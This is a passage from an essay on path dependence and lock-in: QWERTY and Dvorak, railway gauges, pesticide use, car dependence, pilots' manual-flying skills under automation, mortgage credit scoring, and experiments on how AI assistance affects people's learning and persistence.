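QWERTY's early lead was also small. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival inventors soon found ways to print without typebars. Two of their successful machines, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words.

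Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers developed it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Touch typists memorised where the keys were, so changing layouts now meant weeks of retraining. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted the layout employers had. David adds that a small lead could have been enough to make a layout the standard if people chose the one they expected others to choose. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, and over the next decade the main makers of machines without typebars began offering it as an option.

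QWERTY lost most of its mechanical advantage around 1895, when typewriters that let the typist see her work went on sale. On these machines it mattered less which typebars were next to each other. The layout has therefore outlived its original purpose by more than a century.

### Whether QWERTY was a mistake

David concluded that the industry had standardised "on the wrong system". He relied partly on US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which, he wrote, had shown that retraining typists to use Dvorak would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

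*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) challenged the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard layout was better than QWERTY. Much of that evidence came from its inventor, August Dvorak, who stood to earn licence fees if employers adopted the layout. According to Galbraith and Kay, he conducted and wrote up a 1944 Navy study as a lieutenant commander. The Navy then ordered several thousand Dvorak typewriters, but the Treasury blocked the order.

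In 1956 Earl Strong tested 20 typists for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government. The Dvorak typists made more errors than the QWERTY typists in one-minute and five-minute tests, and Strong advised the government not to switch. Galbraith and Kay call the study carefully controlled, but 20 typists are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either layout. Other reviewers have interpreted the research more favorably to Dvorak. In 1980 Hisao Yamada estimated that Dvorak users typed 15% to 20% faster in short timed tests, and faster still in routine office work.

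The size of the gain determines whether switching is worthwhile. Suppose a typist loses twenty days of output while retraining. She recovers the loss in 50 working days if she then types 40% faster, but if she types only 5% faster she needs 400, and may have changed jobs by then. A beginner has no habit to unlearn, so even a 5% gain would be worthwhile if her future employers' machines offered the faster layout.

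Computers removed the equipment problem, because anyone can now change the layout in a settings menu, but hardly anyone does. Galbraith and Kay take this as evidence that QWERTY survives on its merits. Lock-in would produce the same result, because experienced typists already know QWERTY and most beginners learn on keyboards with QWERTY printed on the keys.

A better reason to doubt that QWERTY does much harm is that few people would gain much from a new layout. Galbraith and Kay cite research on 168,000 volunteers, which found that self-taught typists with varied finger habits could type almost as fast as people trained to use ten fingers. If formal training makes so little difference, a new layout probably wouldn't make much either. Their direct case for QWERTY's efficiency on modern keyboards is weaker. It relies on how often typists alternate hands in fifteen common letter combinations,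 and they acknowledge that a standard formula for movement times slightly favours Dvorak.

The later research therefore supports one half of David's account better than the other. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for the claim that QWERTY's development was path dependent, although he and Galbraith now reject that reading. Sholes did not choose the layout by accident, since it was an excellent solution for his machine, but trained typists could still be the reason it survived after the 1890s. Nobody has shown that a better layout would have saved people much time.

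### A laboratory test of getting stuck

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan's *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009) describes a laboratory experiment in which groups of four people repeatedly chose between two platforms. The experimenters decided which platform was better, whereas nobody can be sure which real keyboard layout is better.

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment and described its rules in detail. Each group resembled a market with two buyers and two sellers. A player earned more when more players of the opposite type chose the same platform, and less when the other player of her own type did. For the first five rounds only one platform was open. For the next ten, everyone chose freely. In one version, the payoffs after entry fees were:

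| Situation | Payoff per round |
|---|---|
| All four on the better platform | 9 each |
| All four on the worse platform | 7 each |
| One player alone on either platform | 1 for that player |

If everyone is on the worse platform, the payoff for a player who moves alone drops from 7 to 1, so in theory the group can get stuck there. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes Hossain and Morgan's report that none of their sixty markets got stuck on the worse platform. According to HKUST (2010), the business school where Hossain worked, this held even when the worse platform had been the only one for the first third of the market's life. When the better platform arrived late and cost more to enter, it took four rounds to reach 90% of the market. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of QWERTY lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

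Heggedal and Helland got the same result with 48 new players, then changed a single payoff. A player who was the only one of her type on the worse platform, alongside both players of the opposite type, now received 19 instead of 8. This did not change which outcomes were stable. Even so, when the worse platform opened first, the better platform's share was below 30% over the final ten rounds, compared with over 80% from the ninth round on under the original payoffs. Even when the better platform opened first, it ended with only about half of the market. The players seem to have repeated whatever had recently paid well, so an occasional payoff of 19 kept bringing them back to the worse platform.

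Even these groups did not reproduce QWERTY-style lock-in, because they failed to settle on either platform. In the last set of rounds, players changed platform 27% of the time, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Starting with the worse platform still had a lasting effect. With the larger payoff, it lowered a player's chance of choosing the better platform by about 11 percentage points, even when Heggedal and Helland controlled for the player's earlier earnings and choices.

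These experiments test whether people can coordinate a move, and small groups often can. They leave out the need to retrain, which mattered most to David's typists, because players could change platforms every round without learning anything new. If all four players moved to the better platform with ten rounds left, each would gain 20 points in total. If each had to pay a retraining fee of more than 20 points, they would do better to stay, however well they coordinated. With a fee of 5 points, the group should still move, but the first player to switch would lose 11 points in that round if nobody followed.

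### Railway gauge

A railway's gauge is the distance between its rails. George Stephenson, an English engineer who had worked on coal tramways, used their gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which he began in the late 1820s. Other British engineers copied it, and railways in much of Europe and North America followed. More than half of the world's railways now use it. Engineers generally agree that a wider gauge would allow faster and steadier trains but make lines more expensive to build.

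Puffert studied how railway gauges spread in North America. The first lines mostly connected towns to rivers and ports, so their engineers had little reason to match distant railways. Later builders copied their neighbours so they could exchange wagons with them. This produced regions that each had their own gauge. Most of the American South, for instance, used a five-foot gauge.

The mismatch became expensive as trade between regions grew, because workers at the boundary had to unload every wagon or lift it onto different wheels. Suppose a southern railway sends 60 wagons a day to other southern lines and 40 to the North. If each change of gauge costs £1, it pays £40 a day. It would pay £60 if it alone converted to the northern gauge, but nothing if every southern line converted. Once more than half of its wagons go north, it gains by converting alone, and its conversion gives its neighbours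 more reason to follow.

A few southern lines with heavy northern traffic converted early. The rest converted together in 1886, in a matter of days, after half a century of separate gauges. Their managers agreed on a date, and crews drove new spikes in advance so that they could shift one rail inwards by three inches. This brought the gauge to 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the northern standard for the same wagons to run on both.

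The southern railways could leave their old gauge more easily than typists could leave QWERTY. The railways were large organisations with few managers, who could make an agreement and check that others kept to it. Each railway also owned the equipment it paid to convert, and so kept the benefit. Train drivers did not have to relearn their jobs, because they drove the same way on either gauge. In David's account, typists were scattered among thousands of offices, and an employer who retrained one might soon lose her to a competitor.

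The mixture of railway gauges caused an obvious loss once long-distance traffic grew, but the first builders could hardly have foreseen how much there would be. A wider gauge everywhere might have been better than Stephenson's standard gauge, but converting the world's standard-gauge lines now would mean replacing rolling stock and rebuilding many bridges, tunnels and platforms. Spain, Russia and India inherited wider gauges and mostly kept them. Adapters also reduce the pressure to standardise, as with some Spanish trains that adjust the distance between their wheels when they change gauge.

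### Chemical pest control

Typists and railways stayed with a technology because they had invested in it. Farmers who sprayed insecticide also damaged the alternative, integrated pest management, because insecticide kills the pests' natural enemies as well as the pests. Cowan and Gunby (1996), in *Sprayed to Death*, studied why chemical control stayed dominant even where integrated pest management seemed better. Integrated pest management relies on natural enemies, the timing of planting and harvest, and regular insect counts in the field. Farmers spray only when the counts show that they need to.

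Synthetic insecticides such as DDT became widely available after the Second World War. They were cheap and worked quickly, and a farmer could use them without knowing much about insects. But many also killed the spiders, wasps and beetles that ate the pests. The surviving pests multiplied with fewer enemies, and some insects that had never done much harm became pests. Some pests also evolved resistance, so farmers sprayed more often or bought stronger chemicals.

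An invented example shows why it was hard to stop spraying. With its natural predators intact, a farm loses £50 of crops per hectare each year to pests. One spraying costs £20 and cuts the damage to £20, so the farmer saves £10 in the first year. After several years the predators are gone and he needs three sprayings, which bring his annual cost to £80, including the remaining £20 of damage. If he stopped, he would lose £200 of crops in the first year, £120 in the second and £70 in the third before the predators fully recovered and the annual loss returned to £50.

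Stopping therefore costs him £150 more over the first three years than continuing to spray. He then saves £30 a year and breaks even at the end of the eighth year, but a farmer with a loan to repay might go out of business in the first year.

A farmer may also be unable to give up insecticide on his own. Spray drifts in from neighbouring fields, and predators that breed in his field fly into sprayed fields nearby and die. How long he must wait for the predators to recover then depends on what the whole district does, much as the cost of changing gauge depended on a railway's neighbours.

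Expertise followed a similar course. Integrated pest management needs people who can identify insects, count them and interpret the counts. When farmers switched to spraying on a fixed schedule, they needed these people less. Farmers who later wanted to spray less had to find knowledge that few people had a commercial reason to acquire. This is the historical case most similar to Ruth's firm.

Insecticide resistance weakened this lock-in in some places. Cotton growers in Texas adopted integrated methods around 1970, after the tobacco budworm, a caterpillar, became resistant to their insecticides. Spraying had become so ineffective that it was no longer the safe choice. The growers also had help from public researchers, who had kept studying insect ecology when few farmers would have paid for it. Elsewhere, many farmers still rely mainly on chemicals.

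The first farmers to spray pesticides probably did not make an avoidable error, since the gains were immediate and few of them could have predicted the damage. Later farmers knew more, and starting the same cycle in a new district looks more like a mistake where experts had already seen predators disappear and resistance spread. But a farmer who sprayed when everyone else in the district did may have had no better option on his own.

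### Car dependence

Cars have changed more of the world around them than any keyboard or insecticide has. When most customers can drive, a supermarket can move from the town centre to cheaper land on the edge. Shopping then becomes harder for people without cars, and some of them buy one for that reason, even though cars themselves have not improved.

*The Political Economy of Car Dependence* (Mattioli, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) describes five parts of the car-dependent transport system: the car industry, road building, urban sprawl, public transport and the culture of car ownership. It argues that the parts support one another, so a policy that changes only one may achieve little. For instance, a new bus line will attract few passengers in a suburb where houses are far apart and every employer offers free parking.

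Building rules can make a city more dependent on cars. Many cities have required developers to provide a minimum number of parking spaces. If a city requires one space for every 25 square metres of shop, and each space with its share of the driveway takes up 25 square metres, the car park for a single-storey shop covers as much land as the shop. Shops then stand further apart, which makes walking between them less pleasant and driving more necessary. Planners then see that nearly everyone drives and conclude that the city needs the parking.

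Public transport can also enter a loop in which falling ridership and service cuts reinforce each other. Suppose twelve hourly buses carry 600 passengers over a twelve-hour day. A passenger who arrives at random waits 30 minutes on average. If a third of the passengers buy cars and the company cuts service in proportion, eight buses remain and the average wait rises to 45 minutes. Some of the remaining 400 passengers will then leave too. The company could prevent this by keeping all twelve buses, but somebody would have to cover the lost fares.

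Dependence on cars has lasted for most of a century in the United States and for several decades in much of Europe. It is harder to call a mistake than QWERTY, because the benefits and harms fall on different people. Families that drive may gain larger houses and a wider choice of jobs, while teenagers and old people who cannot drive lose independence, and people beside busy roads breathe the exhaust.

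Some organisations also gain from keeping transport dependent on cars, which distinguishes this case from David's keyboards. David rejected the theory that typewriter makers had suppressed Dvorak's layout, but Mattioli and colleagues give the car industry and its alliances with governments a central role in car dependence. Car factories employ many people, and politicians are reluctant to endanger those jobs. A city that wants to depend less on cars therefore has to overcome opposition as well as pay for new buses.

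A few places have partly reversed their dependence on cars. Dutch cities were making room for cars in the 1950s and 1960s, but after protests over road deaths and the 1973 oil crisis they began building separate cycle paths and restricting traffic. Their old centres were still compact enough for cycling, which gave them an advantage over many American suburbs. Buffalo, New York, abolished its minimum parking requirements in 2017. The change affects new buildings at once, but existing car parks will remain until somebody redevelops the land.

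### How people got out

The chosen keyboard layout and railway gauge became more useful as more people adopted them. Insecticides and cars did too, but their alternatives also became worse. Both things happened at Ruth's firm, where the auditors and deadlines adapted to the software while the staff lost their skill.

If the alternative to a technology is still intact, people who want to switch mainly have to agree on a date, as the southern railways did. If the alternative has decayed, they also have to rebuild it and bear the losses while they wait.

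| Case | What adapted | What made leaving possible |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Typists' training, then the machines | Few people have left |
| Southern railway gauge | Track and rolling stock | Few decision-makers, a common date, cheap conversion |
| Insecticides | Insect populations, farmers' knowledge | Failure of the chemicals, surviving public expertise |
| Cars | Housing, shops, parking rules, public transport | Political pressure and public investment, only in part |

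The easy conversion and the surviving expertise both depended on earlier decisions. If southern engineers had chosen a gauge of seven feet, crews would have had to do far more than move one rail by three inches. If Texas had employed no insect ecologists in the 1960s, its cotton growers would have had much less help against the budworm. People who want to be able to abandon a technology later can therefore prepare by keeping systems compatible or by paying someone to preserve the older knowledge.

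Case histories are less useful for judging how common lock-in is, because writers choose QWERTY for having survived and seldom write about technologies that users dropped without difficulty. If 20 of 1,000 widely used technologies had become locked in, a historian who studied four of those 20 would write much the same book as if 500 had. An estimate of how common lock-in is should also count technologies like the slide rule, which engineers gave up for the pocket calculator.

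No country spent the twentieth century typing on Dvorak keyboards, so estimates of the losses from QWERTY depend on small experiments, some run by people with a stake in the answer. The lack of a comparison also affects claims that a technology won because it was best. Galbraith and Kay can show that QWERTY suited the machine of 1873, but its survival alone does not show that it was the best layout for the machines of 1920.

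Railway gauges come closest to a repeated test of path dependence. Different regions began with different gauges, and some neighbouring regions with similar terrain and traffic kept different gauges for decades. This is better evidence of path dependence than the survival of a single keyboard layout. It is not evidence about skill, however, because a change of gauge left railway workers as capable as before.

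## Automation in use for decades: aircraft and credit scoring

Autopilots do flying that pilots would otherwise practise. Airline pilots have used them for generations, and since the 1980s computers have also done much of their navigation. American mortgage lenders have relied on credit scores since the mid-1990s. Both fields have had time for skills to fade and for rules and equipment to adapt.

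### What airline pilots forget

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines in a simulator. They had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point to the next. All the pilots had originally trained to fly without such help.

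The pilots first followed a programmed route in three ways: with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer), and by hand without one. Only two of them said they ever practised the third way. Casner and colleagues counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or well off course. These are the errors during the arrival phase, out of 48 assignments of each kind:

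| Error | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Speed | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Altitude | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The differences were not statistically significant, but a study of sixteen pilots could easily miss a moderate effect. Pilots had more trouble during a missed approach, when they break off a landing and climb away. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they strayed from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions.

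The same pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, a skill none of them still practised. Fifteen tuned the first beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But only one pilot made no errors. Four missed a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart, seven misjudged the point at which they had to give up the landing, and three flew below the minimum height.

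Casner and colleagues then secretly switched off the warning system and made instruments fail. All sixteen pilots noticed that an altimeter was lagging, but the five who did not check it against the others left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading went wrong, fifteen pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-eye skills last if people learn them well, while the mental skills of flying need regular use. A 1971 experiment found the same pattern in pilots who stopped flying for four months. Airline pilots keep flying, so in principle they could maintain their mental skills by following what the computer does. But in the simulator, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when it was not. Pilots whose minds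 wandered more also made more navigation errors.

That correlation fits the idea that inattention erodes skill, but it could also arise because pilots who were always weak at navigation find it harder to follow. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Their reassuring result about hand-flying applies only to pilots who once mastered it. They warned that the result might not hold for future pilots if flying schools taught less hand-flying.

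Other tests of hand-flying have been less reassuring. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) reported that 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since a 200-foot altitude deviation would fail a licence test but Casner and colleagues would not have counted it as an error.

### Pilots who land often and pilots who seldom do

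Some airline pilots get far more practice than others. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a European airline. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous month and the first officers 16.6. The airline scheduled almost all of them for the test as part of their normal duties, which avoided the risk that only confident pilots would volunteer.

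Near the end of a simulated night flight to Munich, the autopilot and flight director failed. The pilots had to land by hand, following radio beams that mark the path to the runway. Seven captains (26%) strayed further from the path than a licence test allows, compared with two first officers (7%). The captains' typical error was also more than twice that of the first officers.

But the captains were twenty years older on average, had left flight school twenty years earlier and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) separated some of these explanations with a similar test of 126 randomly selected pilots, comparing captains and first officers on both kinds of route. The kind of route predicted performance best, with long-haul pilots doing worse, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school.

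This is good evidence for the practice effect, but automation is only partly responsible. Short-haul pilots use autopilots too, but they stay in practice because they take off and land several times a day, while a long-haul crew may share one landing after ten hours in the air. Long-haul pilots would get fewer landings even in an aircraft with no autopilot.

The reliance effect has much weaker support. In Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), the consultant Sunjoo Advani presents a survey of training managers and chief pilots at just over twenty airlines. Some said less experienced pilots practise hand-flying less than experienced ones. Others said pilots avoid hand-flying because they fear a deviation will show up in flight data monitoring, the airline's routine check of recorded flights.

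Lack of practice may be part of the reason. But these are managers' impressions, and many of their airlines discourage or forbid hand-flying with passengers on board, so even a confident pilot would use the autopilot.

Advani also cites recorded flights from one airline outside Europe, where 25% to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. That suggests poor technique, but without figures from earlier years it does not show a decline.

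### Airspace that depends on the autopilot

The institutional effect is much easier to see because regulators have written it down. Until the late 1990s, aircraft above 29,000 feet had to stay at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to cut that minimum to 1,000 feet with its *Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum Operations* (1997), a rule for aircraft between 29,000 and 41,000 feet. The new spacing started over the North Atlantic in 1997 and reached the United States, Canada and Mexico on 20 January 2005. Most of the world now uses it.

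When aircraft had to be 2,000 feet apart vertically, they could cruise at seven levels in this band, from 29,000 to 41,000 feet. With 1,000 feet between them, they can use thirteen. The smaller gap leaves less room for error. If two aircraft, one above the other, each stray 300 feet towards each other, they are still 1,400 feet apart under the old spacing but only 400 feet apart under the new one.

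Each aircraft therefore needs equipment that holds its altitude precisely. The US rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix G to Part 91*, requires two independent systems for measuring altitude, an alarm, and an automatic control system that keeps the aircraft within 65 feet of its level in calm air (130 feet for some older designs). According to the FAA's *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019), the automatic system must be on during level cruise, except when the crew has to disengage it, for example because of turbulence.

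If the system fails before the aircraft enters this airspace, the pilot should ask for a route that avoids the airspace. If the system fails after entry, the pilot reports the failure and asks to leave, and the controller restores the 2,000-foot gap or keeps other aircraft away horizontally. The FAA makes exceptions for military aircraft, air ambulances and aircraft that climb through the airspace without levelling off. China and Mongolia bar aircraft that don't meet the standard.

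A controller can therefore handle one failure easily by clearing some space around that aircraft. It would be much harder if every crew had to fly by hand. On a stretch of route with ten aircraft at each level, going back to the old spacing would cut the total from 130 to 70. The other 60 would have to fly lower, where jets burn more fuel, or take another route, or stay on the ground.

This dependence has little to do with pilots' skill. A captain who could hold her altitude perfectly by hand would still have to use the automatic system, and retraining every pilot would not change the number of flight levels. The rule also affected aircraft owners who had managed without the equipment. When the FAA extended the spacing to domestic flights, AVweb's *FAA Issues RVSM Rule* reported that the necessary upgrades were costly and that a trade association was "disappointed".

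Autopilots still hold a flight level better than people do over long periods, and the extra levels let more aircraft fly at efficient heights. Airlines might well keep using autopilots in cruise even if no rule required it, so none of this shows that aviation is locked in to a bad choice.

The rule does remove one chance to practise. Pilots now almost never fly by hand at 35,000 feet, where an aircraft handles differently in the thin air, although cruising straight and level would teach them little about landing. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 at that height over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. One accident cannot show how common this weakness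 is, but the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator study had trouble with the same kind of failure.

### Advice to practise

Regulators have responded mostly with advice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) first issued a bulletin on hand-flying in 2013 and revised it as *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025). In it, EASA encourages airlines to include hand-flying in simulator training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights. It advises them to consider the weather, traffic and crew workload when judging whether conditions are suitable, and to keep hand-flying outside airspace with reduced separation. EASA did not consider the problem serious enough for a binding safety directive.

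Airlines' policies on hand-flying differ widely. EASA found that some European airlines required full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. Regulators differ too. EASA noted that the FAA's 2022 guidance suggests extensive hand-flying on normal flights, and called for a more careful assessment of when pilots should do it. Since 2019, US rules have also required airlines' simulator training to include hand-flown arrivals and departures and the loss of reliable airspeed.

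It is hard to say how well any of this works. The difference between long-haul and short-haul pilots suggests that frequent practice helps. But in Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suspected that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, so pilots don't learn to diagnose new ones. None of these studies gave some pilots extra practice and compared them with pilots who got no extra practice.

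Hand-flying practice on passenger flights also carries risk, because it means using less automation, which EASA credits with a substantial part of the improvement in flight safety. Automation makes routine work more precise and leaves the crew more time to watch for problems. Suppose it cuts serious accidents from ten to two in every ten million flights, and better-practised pilots would have prevented one of the remaining two. Automation would then have prevented eight accidents despite the loss of skill. Extra hand-flying would prevent a ninth, but it would improve safety overall only if the practice caused fewer accidents than it prevented.

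Pilots may have an easier way to practise the mental skills. While the autopilot is flying, a pilot can estimate the aircraft's position or plan its descent, then compare her answer with the computer's. This would exercise the skills that were weakest in the simulator without changing the aircraft's flight level. Casner and colleagues recommended more active monitoring of this kind, but doubted whether people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

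### How a credit score became part of a mortgage

Mortgage underwriters used to read an applicant's pay slips, bank statements and record of past debts to decide whether to lend. A credit score reduces the debt record to one number, usually between 300 and 850, that ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments. The company now called FICO introduced its general-purpose score in 1989.

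Mortgage lenders adopted credit scoring largely because of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies, chartered by Congress, that buy home loans from lenders and turn them into securities. In 1995 both companies urged lenders to use FICO scores and introduced software that assessed whole applications. Freddie Mac advised underwriters to give applicants with scores above 660 only a basic review and to be cautious with those below 620. Lenders that wanted to sell their loans had good reason to follow the same standard.

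Credit scores later came to affect the price of a loan as well as the decision to lend. Since 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have charged an upfront fee that depends on the borrower's score and the size of her down payment. Lenders normally obtain a score from each of the three national credit bureaus and use the middle one. If an applicant scores 731, 738 and 752, the lender uses 738. If the fee were 1% for scores below 740 and 0.75% for scores of 740 or more, she would pay $750 more on a $300,000 loan than if her middle score were 740.

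Investors who buy the securities also use the scores to estimate how many borrowers will default or repay early. Their models draw on data from decades of loans with FICO scores. A new score has no such history until somebody calculates what past borrowers would have scored. Lenders' software, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's fees, and investors' models therefore all have to be compatible with one another.

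### Nineteen years to admit a rival

The three credit bureaus launched a competing score, VantageScore, in 2006. Many credit-card companies and other lenders began to use it, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac continued to require old versions of the FICO score. In 2018 Congress told their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, to set up a process for approving other scores. The agency wrote the rules in 2019 and approved two newer models in October 2022, one from FICO and one from VantageScore. It planned a transition of several years.

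In July 2025 the agency announced that lenders could choose VantageScore 4.0 for loans they sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. This came seven years after the law and nineteen years after the rival score first appeared. The two companies still had to work out how to price and process the loans.

Some of the delay was justified, because lenders who can choose between two scores for each applicant will tend to submit the higher one. A borrower with 735 on one scale and 745 on the other would get the lower fee in the example above, although she is no less likely to default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have to raise fees elsewhere or accept more risk for the same money.

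FICO raised its price for a mortgage score by 41%, from $3.50 in 2024 to $4.95 in 2025, which suggests that it faced little competition. Lenders kept buying because they could not sell most of their loans without the score. They might have accepted the increase anyway, since three scores cost about $15, a tiny part of the cost of arranging a mortgage. Even so, this lock-in was unusually simple, because a rule stopped lenders from switching to another score that they could have used without relearning anything.

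### Changing the supplier without changing the method

Lock-in to one supplier of credit scores is a separate problem from lock-in to automated scoring, and solving the first may do nothing about the second. If every lender switched from FICO to VantageScore, a formula would still rank the applicants, and underwriters would get no more practice at judging them without one.

In November 2025, Fannie Mae stopped requiring a minimum credit score of 620 for loans that its own software assesses, and let the software weigh the whole application instead. This made FICO's score slightly less important but left more of the decision to the software.

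Lenders can still underwrite by hand, but, as with aircraft, the rules require a wider margin of safety when people do the job. Fannie Mae has generally limited a borrower's monthly debt payments to 36% of income when a person assesses the loan, or up to 45% if the borrower has a high enough credit score and enough savings. When its software assesses the loan, the limit has been 50%. Manual underwriting also usually requires a credit score, so it only partly reverses the delegation.

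There is little evidence about whether underwriters have lost their skill. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared risky, low-documentation loans to borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620. The loans just above 620 defaulted about 10% to 25% more often, even though those borrowers had slightly better scores. Keys and colleagues argued that lenders checked applicants above 620 less carefully because they could sell those loans more easily.

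*Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) disputed that explanation, arguing that lenders had taken 620 as a rule of thumb from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidance and looked harder at everyone below it, whether or not they could sell the loan. On either account, lenders examined some applicants less closely because of their scores. Neither study tested how well underwriters could judge an application without a score, so neither establishes a practice effect. They also didn't test whether less skilled underwriters delegate more.

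There is better evidence that automated scoring has lasted because it works. Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002), in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, found that Freddie Mac's software predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters and approved more applicants, including more from groups that lenders had served poorly. All three worked for Freddie Mac, which stood to benefit from a favorable finding. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2013), in *The Impact of Credit Scoring on Consumer Lending*, found that automated scoring raised a large car-finance company's profits by about $1,000 a loan. The company asked riskier borrowers for larger down payments and offered safer ones larger loans.

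A lender with those results would probably keep automated scoring even if its underwriters had kept their skills. The gains are smaller for people who have never borrowed, because a formula that relies on past debts has little data on them. An underwriter who reads their rent payments and bank statements may still judge them better, and a lender that no longer employs anyone who can do this will probably turn some of them away.

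## Experiments on skill after AI assistance and on later reliance

Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. Generative AI is new enough that researchers can create a comparison group themselves, by choosing at random who may use AI while practising a task and then testing everyone without it. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able at the start, so a lower score in the AI group is evidence of the practice effect.

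### School mathematics and a new programming library

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with nearly a thousand high-school students. Some practised mathematics with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a guarded version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest without AI. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a later study of a learning platform, students with the plain chatbot did 48% better during practice than those who never had AI, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it, which would mean averaging about 50 marks if the others averaged 60.

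The guarded version removed most of this loss. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students with the plain chatbot tried to use it as a crutch.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among professional programmers. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python every week but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several jobs at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and one group had an AI assistant that could write all the code. They all took a quiz a few minutes later.

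The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group that coded by hand averaged 67% (about 65% in the chart), according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, so the average AI user scored below about three quarters of the hand coders. The estimate is imprecise because so few people took part. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be anywhere from 4 to 30 percentage points.

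The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They scored furthest behind the hand coders on debugging questions, perhaps because the hand coders had made more mistakes and had to fix them. Programmers also need to know how to debug to check an AI's code, so someone who never learns may not notice when she should stop delegating.

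### Less skill or less effort

A low score without AI could mean that people know less or that they try less hard. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for both effects in three experiments with people they recruited online. Participants practised fractions or reading questions, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solution to each fraction problem, so a participant only had to type "answer?" to get it. It then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems, which they could try or skip:

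| | Fractions | Fractions, repeated | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Gap in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.69) | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.36) | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.73) |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The first experiment had a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people in the AI group could meet this threshold by copying answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. If both groups had contained the same share of weak participants, about 44 weak participants would have stayed in the AI group. If those 44 had solved none of the final problems, the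 rest of the AI group would have averaged 75%, as good as the group without AI, so in the worst case the flaw could explain the whole gap.

In the repeat experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with three easy problems before anyone had AI. The rule then removed about 12% of each group, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points, or one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. This result is the most reliable of the three because it comes from the largest sample and a fairer comparison.

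Skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment, even if the AI group could have solved every extra problem it skipped. The rest came from wrong answers, though people who try less hard also make more mistakes. People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so the AI group had probably either missed some useful practice or lost patience.

The distinction between missing knowledge and reduced effort matters for reversing delegation, because knowledge takes practice to acquire, whereas a bonus might restore effort at once. Liu and colleagues paid participants a flat fee and told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, so those who resented losing the AI had little reason to persevere.

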